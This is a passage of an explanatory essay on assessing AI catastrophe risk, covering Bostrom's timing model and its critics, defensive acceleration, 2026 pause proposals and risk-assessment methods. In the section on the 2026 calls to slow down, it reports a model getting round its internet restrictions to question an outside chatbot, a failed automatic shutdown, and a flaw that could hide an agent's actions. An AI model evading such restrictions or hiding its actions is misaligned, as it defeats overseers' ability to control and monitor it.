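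The 97% figure depends heavily on a remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence didn't cure ageing and raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The figure also depends on counting a year in the distant future as much as next year. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33. The highest acceptable risk then falls to 44%, or to 72% if life after the launch is twice as good.

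Bostrom also points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. He accounts for this reluctance to gamble with a formula that values a life twice as long at only about 1.67 times as much. Under this formula, the coin flip is a bad bet and a later launch is generally better.

People can also wait for the operation to become safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment for people now alive comes when the launch risk has fallen to:

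(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%), *m*₁ is the rate after it (0.07%), and *r* is how fast safety research reduces the launch risk. This resembles the earlier waiting rule, but the harm from waiting is now ordinary deaths instead of extinction. If *r* is 5% a year, people should launch once the chance that everyone dies has fallen to 32%, which takes about nine years from a starting risk of 50%.

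Safety research will probably advance unevenly. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. A month's pause just before deployment could therefore improve safety much more than a month's delay years earlier.

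In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause should be shorter if tests go well, or if nearly finished systems are already helping people make bioweapons, which would make a long wait more dangerous. It should be longer if tests go badly and the systems need more work, and it could also be longer if doctors found an effective treatment for ageing.

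Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and trying to delay it could do harm in other ways, for instance by driving the work into secret military projects. He also counts only people alive now.

### Whose lives count?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström names Bostrom as one of the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI, but finds the push for speed in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He objects, among other things, that it ignores future generations, whose interests were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom says openly that he has left them for later. Häggström replies that this lets Bostrom disown the recommendation if anyone objects, while policymakers may still act on it. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chose to publish first.

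The omission can reverse the conclusion. The table combines Bostrom's assumptions about lifespan with the earlier example, in which the launch risk starts at 10% and falls by 5% a year, and the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1%.

| Wait before launch | Average remaining life of people now alive | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,260 years | 90.0% |
| 10 years | 1,030 years | 93.0% |
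| 33 years | 625 years | 94.9% |

Launching immediately is best if only people now alive count, because more than half of them would die during a 33-year wait, but waiting is best if only humanity's survival counts.

We can combine the two by asking how long humanity's future might be. Suppose that if humanity survives, a population the size of today's will live on for another 100,000 years, which is 100,000 years of future life for each person now alive. The 33-year wait makes this future 4.9 percentage points more likely, which is worth 4,900 years per person now alive, but each living person loses 635 years. Waiting is clearly better in this case. If humanity would last only another 1,000 years, the gain is 49 years, and launching immediately is better. The two choices are equally good if humanity would last about 13,000 years.

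Counting future people doesn't always lower the acceptable risk. They lose little from a delay, because most of them would be born after the launch anyway, but they could lose a great deal if nobody ever built superintelligence. Jones tests this by giving the future much more weight, assuming that γ is 2 and that AI makes everyone infinitely rich. If the AI doesn't lengthen lives, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3%. If it also halves mortality, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation benefits too.

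Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population, so someone who wants to maximise total well-being would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. But if the Earth could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births. The total number of years lived would not change, so this reason for accepting a 50% risk would no longer apply.

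Bostrom answered similar criticisms in an online discussion of his paper. He said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but it might be part of a more plausible view and was worth working out separately, as his earlier papers had done for the view that counts all future generations. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to treating every possible future person equally.

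His critics agreed that governments don't treat future people equally, but said this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. They are right, and even modest concern for the future makes a large difference. One commenter suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with a 50% starting risk, they would then wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 17%.

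People alive now may also care about what happens after their deaths. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one to save their grandparents. Häggström objects that this still covers only people now alive and leaves out the wish some of them have for humanity to continue. He guesses that most ordinary people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in order to live to 1,000, which a survey could test.

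### Who agreed to the operation?

Unlike a patient who can refuse surgery, people could not opt out of the launch of a superintelligence. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be too demanding, since this would amount to a ban. But he considers the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent at all.

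A defender of an early launch could reply that some people would die during a delay, and that they haven't agreed to wait either. This is a good reason to seek consent from the old and the sick as well as the young and healthy, but it doesn't justify launching without asking the public. Without some form of public consent, a few company heads and politicians would probably make the choice. Growiec and Prettner warn that such people may be far more willing to gamble than the average person.

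Another critic points to a footnote in which Bostrom says the launch risk could also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, but it is arguably better than the first because the survivors could have descendants.

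Bostrom replied that the 97% figure is only the threshold for a gain in life expectancy, and that the model isn't meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the outcomes are equally good or bad. Both replies are fair, but they mean that life expectancy alone can't settle the question. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and he notes that anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk.

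### What if the benefits or the pause never come?

Superintelligence might not extend life as much as Bostrom assumes, or only the rich and powerful might benefit. If 10% of people lived another 1,400 years on average after a successful launch, and the rest lived their usual 40, launching would still raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 77%. If only 1% benefited, the threshold would be 25%. A launch can therefore raise the average even when nearly everyone takes the risk without gaining any years. Some critics also worry about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI, which the calculation leaves out.

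Longer lives might also come from ordinary medical research or narrower AI, and Bostrom agrees that this would be a reason to wait. When he assumes that mortality would fall as far without superintelligence as with it, the best pause becomes longer, though usually not dramatically. The critics object that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is. If it is likely within a few decades, a young person has much less reason to accept the risk of superintelligence now.

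Competition also undermines the plan to hurry and then pause, because it encourages companies to hurry but discourages them from pausing. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause would be one in which the leading developer paused only for as long as its lead over its rivals lasted. But he says leads are now only a few months long, and that it is unclear who is ahead. A government could impose a longer pause, but might make it permanent or exempt its own military. An international agreement could cover everyone, but would need strict enforcement, which might lead towards a worldwide totalitarian regime.

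Suppose a pause would cut the launch risk from 20% to 10%, but there is only a 30% chance that it happens. The expected risk is then 17%, a reduction of 3 percentage points instead of 10. Even an actual pause might achieve little if companies spent it improving their products. Bostrom himself says that the value of safety tests depends crucially on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. Anyone who wants to reach the capability quickly should therefore try to secure the pause first, since it will be harder to arrange once several companies are ready to launch.

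## Can society have the protection without the danger?

Some proposals try to separate the AI that protects people from the AI that endangers them, instead of treating AI as a single thing to launch now or later. Governments and companies could fund defence, give defenders the best models first, build narrow tools instead of general ones, or slow the most capable systems while defences catch up.

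### Changing the order of inventions

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) described differential technology development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Bostrom doubted that anyone could block a commercially valuable technology forever, but thought that people could influence which technologies come first. His example was nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules. He wanted defences in place before many countries had weapons based on it.

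*Differential Technology Development* (Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, 2022) divides protective technologies into three groups. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, as filters do for chatbots. Defensive technologies limit the harm, as vaccines do. Substitutes do the same job with less risk. For example, a hospital might use a narrow medical tool instead of a general model.

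The principle is hard to apply when a tool is dual-use. A model that finds software flaws protects Mozilla but also helps a thief. It helps to ask what an attacker could do with a copy of the tool. An attacker could do almost nothing with an air filter but a great deal with such a model, so funders who pay for finding flaws should also pay for repairing them.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

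Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned this principle into a programme he calls "d/acc", where the "d" stands for "defensive", "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential". He introduced it in an essay, *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Both men want faster technological progress, but Buterin wants to favour technologies that make defence easier and spread power more widely.

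In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) lists technologies he would speed up. In biology, he wants cleaner indoor air, wastewater monitoring, portable virus tests and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions. In computing, he wants secure hardware and software that engineers can mathematically prove safe. To counter false information, he favours prediction markets and Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add corrections to posts.

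He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months because several partial defences work together. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and air filters halve that to 1.5. If 60% of people also wear masks and stay home when they test positive, and this cuts the infections they cause by 60%, the number falls to 0.96 and the epidemic shrinks. Without the filters, the number would be 1.92 and the epidemic would grow.

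Buterin links defence to decentralisation for two reasons. He expects that where attack is easy, conflict will continue until a strong ruler takes over, so he thinks democracy depends on good defences. He also thinks central authorities can be dangerous, citing the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that Covid-19 is airborne and the possibility, still disputed, that government-funded research caused the pandemic.

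He found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They argued that if superintelligence might be only about six years away, there may not be time to build all these defences, so someone also has to slow down the danger. The 2023 essay had relied on examples such as smog and the ozone layer, where people repaired the damage after it had begun, which would be impossible if the first mistake killed everyone.

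In 2025 Buterin therefore added two fallbacks. One is legal liability for people who use AI, companies that offer it and companies that develop it. He would also consider making owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks. That would give owners a reason to install patches, which could help with the biggest bottleneck in cybersecurity. But a company can't lose more than it has. If a firm worth $10 million has a 1% chance of letting an AI cause $1 billion in damage, the expected harm is $10 million, but the firm's own expected loss is only $100,000. Compulsory insurance would narrow that gap for ordinary disasters, but not for extinction, because no court would be left to award damages.

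If liability isn't enough, the other fallback is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would authorise every chip, so a government couldn't easily exempt its own military. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligence, and ordinary safety laws usually exempt them.

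This fits awkwardly with decentralisation, since any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's advanced AI. It is still less dangerous than giving one government exclusive use of the chips, because the power to halt AI doesn't let its holder use AI against everyone else. Governments would have to agree to install the mechanism well before an emergency. Buterin calls both fallbacks temporary because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today in about five years.

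### Paying for protection

Many protective tools have no obvious customer, so they depend on public money or charity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says no company can deal with AI's new threats alone and calls for "a society-wide response", according to Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion*. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, pledged $25 billion in October 2025 for health and "AI resilience", but the foundation gave no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

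Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, up from $7.6 million in 2024. That total includes medical research, jobs and community programmes, and the foundation hasn't said how much will go to resilience. Even if all of it did, that would be about $3 per American. The optimal spending on reducing AI risk in Jones's model is usually at least 1% of GDP, or $850 per American. Even a tenth of that would be $85 per American, far more than the foundation has pledged.

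In September 2026 OpenAI also committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, starting with operators of essential services in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The commitment is subsidised access to OpenAI's own tools, as The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefence as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) reports. A water company may well be safer with these tools, but it can't use the subsidy to hire someone to install patches. The programme could also bring OpenAI new customers and so help pay for more capable general models.

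Defensive spending can still be worthwhile even if some of it speeds up general AI. Suppose a grant delivers a protective tool a year earlier, which removes a 0.2% risk, and more capable AI adds a risk of 1% a year. Each week by which the grant speeds up general AI then adds about 0.02 percentage points of risk, so the grant reduces total risk unless it speeds up general AI by more than about ten weeks. Grants for air filters or hospital staff would easily stay under that limit, but a grant to train a large general model for defenders might not.

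Most of this money has only been promised so far, so it's too early to say whether it has made anyone safer. The clearest results come from smaller projects, such as the improved screening software that DNA suppliers now use.

### Giving defenders access first

Companies can also try to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers while defenders use them. Project Glasswing did this for software flaws. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the public version would refuse advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched another model, GPT-6 Cyber, in early November and gave it the company's highest danger rating for cybersecurity.

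OpenAI uses a similar arrangement in biology, offering its GPT-Rosalind model to vetted developers and US government partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, May 2026). It calls this "defensive acceleration", although having a company decide who counts as a defender is close to the centralised approach that Buterin warns against.

Restricted access works best when few organisations have it, but then it protects few people directly. Suppose each trusted organisation has a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker use its account. With 50 organisations, the chance that this happens at least once is 22%. With 1,000, it is over 99%. A stolen account needn't end the defenders' advantage, because the AI company can close it after noticing the theft, whereas it can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

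The arrangement also gives the company and its partners power over everyone else. They could use the model to break into rivals' systems, or favour defenders in their own country. Safeguards can also hinder honest defenders, as Anthropic's did when they blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack.

The best reply is that such power is temporary and that governments can limit it. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so a restriction may need to last only that long. An independent body could publish the criteria for access, hear appeals and include hospitals and software maintainers from many countries. But if each new model brings another restriction, the companies could hold this power for as long as they stay ahead.

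### Narrow tools instead of general systems

Buterin would build AI as a tool that responds to people rather than as a highly autonomous agent. Driverless cars and AI breast screening show that narrow systems can be useful without being able to run a company or write software.

Narrow systems can still be dangerous. For *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed a drug-design program to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. But a program that only designs molecules can't break into another company's computers the way OpenAI's agents did. Building narrow tools therefore reduces the risk of losing control of AI more than it reduces the risk of misuse.

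Because of that difference, narrow tools could have much less risk to offset. By the tournament experts' estimates, AI would have to remove 160% of the other catastrophic risk to offset its own. If narrow tools created no new danger and made the other dangers a tenth worse, they would have to remove only 10%. But the lower figure applies only if people use narrow tools instead of general systems. If companies build general systems anyway, most of AI's own risk remains.

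Narrow tools may not be enough against the largest threats. General models found the flaws in PHP and Firefox, and defenders who gave up such models might lose to attackers who kept using them. Preventing a nuclear war also takes judgement about politics, technology and people at once, which is hard to divide among specialised programs. Supporters of narrow AI can reply that human experts can combine the results of several tools, and that some of the most valuable protections, such as vaccine factories, need little AI. That reply is good for epidemics but weaker for cybersecurity, where people may be too slow to respond to an automated attack.

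### The 2026 calls to slow down

Slowing development of the most capable models would give all these defences more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers could now use an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. He saw the matter as urgent because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

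OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after that attack. It paused again after 20 September, when a model trying to identify someone mentioned in a blog got round its internet restrictions to question an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown failed. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

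OpenAI used the pause to have AI agents search its own defences for flaws. The agents found some that were previously unknown, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool that has since been updated. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the outside investigators METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the investigators haven't verified the fixes. This is some evidence that even a short pause can lead to real repairs, but it isn't evidence that the next model will be safe.

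On 30 November Anthropic said it had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Its chief executive still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Smaller research projects are continuing, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 more employees to safety and related work, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable.

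Amodei wants a law that would extend this wait to 60–90 days for every leading developer. It would also require risk assessments, outside tests, and independent evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Officials would be able to block models whose safeguards don't match their abilities.

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. It calls for limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, and developers could raise those limits as safety improves. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that one suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate it in different ways. The company also hasn't explained what role the government should play or what would happen to developers that broke the rules, according to UA.News' *OpenAI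 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

The US government has so far refused to slow development. In late September President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News and the Associated Press reported. He did sign an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that pressure for new restrictions is growing as the balance of power in Washington shifts.

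### How much time would these measures buy?

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delays. The table shows his median results for companies that apply a waiting period throughout the transition to much more capable AI.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
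|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The effect is small because other research continues while the training run is on hold. All these results come from a model and are highly uncertain, but they suggest that the announced measures provide far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

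Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of how much such delays might reduce the risk. A complete pause of two or three days at the start would cut the chance of permanently losing control from 75% to about 74.7%, and a two-month pause would cut it to about 69%. The scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's own judgements, so it doesn't independently support Lifland's view that much longer delays are necessary.

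Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company has paused at all. In techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company released new models on 9 November. He still believes Anthropic postponed something, because its prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Independent evaluators inside the company could settle such questions if they were free to publish their findings.

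### Who takes the lead during a pause?

A company that pauses may let a more careless rival get ahead. Suppose a careful company's launch of superintelligence carries a 10% risk, which a pause would halve to 5%, while a careless rival's launch carries a 20% risk. If the pause gives the rival a probability *q* of launching first, the expected risk is:

5%(1 − *q*) + 20%*q*

This is below 10% as long as *q* is less than one third. The pause is therefore worthwhile if the company has a comfortable lead, but not if several rivals are just behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

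American companies could slow down together without losing ground to each other, but competition law might treat such an agreement as a cartel. A law binding all of them would solve this. Some critics suspect Anthropic of seeking rules that would keep smaller competitors out. UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply that companies usually win such favours quietly, whereas the public is watching AI regulation closely. Limiting the rules to developers of the most capable models would also help address this concern, though Amodei hasn't said exactly which developers that would include.

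A US law wouldn't bind China. On Amodei's figures, American companies could probably slow down by a few months without losing the lead, if nobody stole their models. A theft could wipe out the lead overnight, so Anthropic sensibly decided to use part of its delay to protect its models.

Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would resume research, but only as fast as the US needed to avoid falling behind. Amodei also supports talks with China, but thinks the US should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. An agreement would be much easier to trust if inspectors could verify how each side was using its computing power.

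## How should the net risk of a general-purpose technology be assessed?

AI is a general-purpose technology, which means that people use it across most of the economy, as they do electricity or computing. One use tells us little about the whole, and nobody can add up thousands of uses. It is more practical to assess one decision at a time, such as whether to allow driverless taxis in a city or release a particular model. That takes six steps:

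1. State the decision and what would happen otherwise.
2. List the dangers it would reduce, increase or create.
3. Estimate how much each danger would change.
4. Check whether the changes affect one another.
5. Assess rare catastrophes separately from everyday harm.
6. Work out who gains and who bears the danger.

### Choosing the baseline

AI companies often assess a model's marginal risk, which is how much the model changes risk relative to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that companies use very different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. This makes their results hard to compare.

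As with biological risks, a baseline that moves with each release can hide a growing danger. If every new model made a catastrophe 10% more likely than the one before, the risk would be almost seven times as high after 20 releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that companies state whether their baseline includes the AI models already available. The Frontier Model Forum describes an alternative baseline that is fixed at one point in time. It makes sense to use both, because the moving baseline shows whether releasing a particular model matters and the fixed one shows how far AI as a whole has changed the danger.

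Comparisons with competitors need particular care. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' safety policies referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly. A company might weaken its safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones, reasoning that strict safeguards achieve little if criminals can use the rival's model. That is plausible for some kinds of misuse, but accidents tend to increase with the number of users. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users whatever its rivals do. Companies also rarely know enough about a rival's safeguards to be sure they are weaker.

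### When separate estimates don't add up

The combined effect of several decisions can differ greatly from the sum of their separate effects. In a discussion of the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, one participant argues that there are only three to ten leading AI developers, so each should account for between a third and a tenth of the total risk. Another objects with an example of three developers, each with an independent 80% probability.

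If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2%. Stopping one of them lowers it only to 96%. Each developer can therefore truthfully claim that it adds about 3 percentage points, even though together they make disaster almost certain. At lower risks, stopping one developer reduces the total roughly in proportion. If each has a 1% chance, the total is about 3%, and stopping one removes about a third of it.

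A government that can regulate all three developers should therefore assess them together. It should also assess protections together, because they add little to one another if they miss the same problems, as alignment tests might.

### Reducing one danger can create another

In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) collected cases where efforts to protect health or the environment created new dangers. They called the danger a policy aims to reduce the target risk, and any danger it adds a countervailing risk. Esty's (1996) review of the book, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, sets out their four types of countervailing risk, which the table applies to AI.

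| Type | Same kind of danger? | Same people? | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Yes | Yes | An AI-written patch removes one flaw from a hospital's computers and adds another |
| Risk substitution | No | Yes | Screening finds more cancers, but some women have treatment they didn't need |
| Risk transfer | Yes | No | Banks install AI defences, so criminals attack small firms instead |
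| Risk transformation | No | No | Surveillance protects a city from terrorists, but officials use it to persecute dissidents |

A single policy can have several of these effects. Graham found that American fuel-economy rules made driving cheaper, so people drove more and saved less fuel than the government had hoped. Carmakers also built smaller cars, in which people were more likely to die in a crash.

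A policy can create a countervailing risk and still be worthwhile. Eating more fish exposes people to a small cancer risk from pollutants, but the benefit to their hearts is usually far larger. Putting less chlorine in drinking water lowers the risk of cancer, but the extra waterborne disease would probably outweigh the gain. The same analysis applies to restrictions on AI, which can hinder defenders. For example, Anthropic's safeguards against misuse blocked Hugging Face's investigation of an attack.

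Graham and Wiener thought regulators often overlook these effects because the new danger falls outside their responsibilities or affects people with little political influence. This is a serious problem for AI because a transport agency counts road deaths and a health ministry counts patients, but neither has to consider whether the same investment speeds up dangerous general models. Esty found Graham and Wiener's advice to "treat the whole patient" too abstract and preferred a small central group of experts with authority across agencies. Such a group could at least compare the agencies' results, but it would still need estimates that nobody has yet made.

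### Do people take more risks when they feel protected?

Some countervailing risks arise because people take less care once they feel safer, which is known as risk compensation. In Munich in the early 1980s, researchers compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes. The two groups had similar crash rates, and observers found that the drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully. But the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat-belt laws had reduced deaths, with no significant sign of riskier driving.

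A simple formula shows how much compensation would cancel a benefit. If a protection removes a share *s* of the danger from each risky act, and people respond by taking *k* times as many risks, the total danger is multiplied by:

*k*(1 − *s*)

If a protection halves the danger of each risk, people cancel out the benefit by taking twice as many risks, but if it removes 90% of the danger, they would have to take ten times as many. Risk compensation is therefore more likely to cancel out a weak protection than a strong one, especially if people believe the weak one is strong.

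Companies, like drivers, can respond to better safety measures by taking more risk. If better filters halve the chance that criminals can misuse a model, but the developer responds by releasing one that would do twice as much damage when misused, the public is no safer. Assessors should therefore measure total harm as well as harm per mile driven or per model released.

### Road deaths against a rare catastrophe

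A hypothetical example shows why rare catastrophes need separate treatment. WHO's *Global status report on road safety 2023* puts the world's road deaths at 1.19 million a year. In the example, a package of AI systems halves that number but has a small chance each year of killing a billion people.

The package saves about 600,000 lives a year, so it breaks even on expected deaths when the yearly chance of the catastrophe is:

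600,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700

It is hard to find out whether the true chance is above or below that. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of no disaster in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*, so *n* years without a disaster rule out a yearly chance above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

| Years without a disaster | Highest yearly chance still plausible | Expected deaths a year at that chance |
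|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100 million |
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600,000 |

It would take about 5,000 years to show from experience alone that the package does more good than harm. Even that estimate assumes that the danger stays constant, but developers replace their models every few months.

A much shorter record could be very persuasive and still mislead people. After a century without a disaster, the AI would have saved 60 million lives and killed nobody. But even if the yearly chance of a disaster were twice the break-even level, so that the package killed more people than it saved on average, a century without a disaster would still have an 89% chance of happening.

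Assessors therefore have to study the steps that would lead to a disaster. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a method for this and applies it to AI-aided cyberattacks. People can check the predictions against yearly damage figures. If a model predicts a tenfold rise and the figures show no change, something is wrong with the model or the data. This works well for frequent harms. For a catastrophe, people can count how often AI agents gain unauthorized access, but not how often that leads to a billion deaths.

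The total also does not show who benefits. About nine in ten road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries, and WHO reports that more than half of those killed are pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. If only rich countries could afford the new cars, halving their road deaths would save about 60,000 lives a year, and the break-even chance would fall to about 1 in 17,000. Most of the people exposed to the danger would then live in poorer countries and get almost none of the protection.

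### What history can show

Many people think AI will make society safer because earlier technologies did. Global life expectancy rose from about 32 years in 1900 to more than 70 today. Natural disasters killed several hundred thousand people a year in the 1920s and 1930s. They now kill well under 100,000 in most years, although the population has quadrupled. Better forecasts, sturdier buildings and faster relief all helped reduce the death toll.

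The same century also produced nuclear weapons and dangerous climate change. Falling death rates can't show that the danger of a catastrophe has fallen, because the danger doesn't appear in the figures in years without one. A world with a 0.1% yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe will usually have the same mortality statistics as a world with no such risk.

The argument also depends on which past events we compare with AI. *AI is Both*, an essay on risk management, compares AI with cars and aviation, which societies learned to regulate after accidents. It also compares AI with the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, which went badly for many other species. Cars and aircraft are a good guide to driverless taxis, but they could never have resisted regulation. The arrival of humans is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because it is a single case and no other species designed us.

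Historians also can't infer from survival alone how high the risk of extinction was, because they exist only in civilisations that survived. If 1,000 civilisations each faced a 50% risk of extinction over 80 years, about 500 would survive, and historians in all of them would find no extinction in their records. Historians in civilisations that had faced almost no risk would find the same.

The long record of human survival under natural hazards is more informative than the record with nuclear weapons. If a species faced a high yearly risk of extinction but survived long enough to do science, it would probably have begun doing science early in its history, not after 200,000 years as humans did. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall use this kind of reasoning to set an upper limit on natural extinction risk. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, which is far too short for a similar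 argument.

The absence of a catastrophe is stronger evidence about its risk if the catastrophe would have left survivors. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would have left many people to record it, so its absence since 1945 is real evidence. But by the 3/*n* rule, it only excludes yearly risks above about 4%. Near misses such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983 are also informative. If there had been ten such incidents, each with a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them would have been about 60%. The weakness of this calculation is that somebody has to estimate the 5% for each incident.

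### Ways to decide without knowing the odds

One approach is to choose the option with the fewest expected deaths. In the road example, suppose one group of experts puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and another puts it at 1 in 500. If we trust them equally, the average is about 1 in 1,000, so we should reject the package. We should accept it only if the pessimists get less than about 30% of the weight. The method is consistent, but the highest estimate can decide the outcome even when the evidence for it is weak.

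A second approach is precaution. Its strict form is to avoid whichever option has the worst possible outcome. This often fails to separate the options, because a pandemic that AI could have stopped might also kill a billion people. A milder form puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is reasonable for a new danger. But demanding proof from experience would be absurd here, because gathering it would take 5,000 years. In that time, the package could have saved 3 billion people from dying on the roads, if nothing else made the roads safer.

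A third approach is to set a limit on acceptable risk in advance. Ziosi and colleagues give examples from other industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, aims for reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in other accidents. For an average American, that is roughly 1 in 2 million a year.

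The hypothetical catastrophe kills one person in eight, so each person's yearly risk of dying in it is one eighth of the chance that it happens that year. The table shows the nuclear standards converted on that basis.

| Standard | Highest acceptable yearly chance of the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| British nuclear, upper limit | 1 in 1,250 |
| Fewest expected deaths | About 1 in 1,700 |
| British nuclear, broadly acceptable | 1 in 125,000 |
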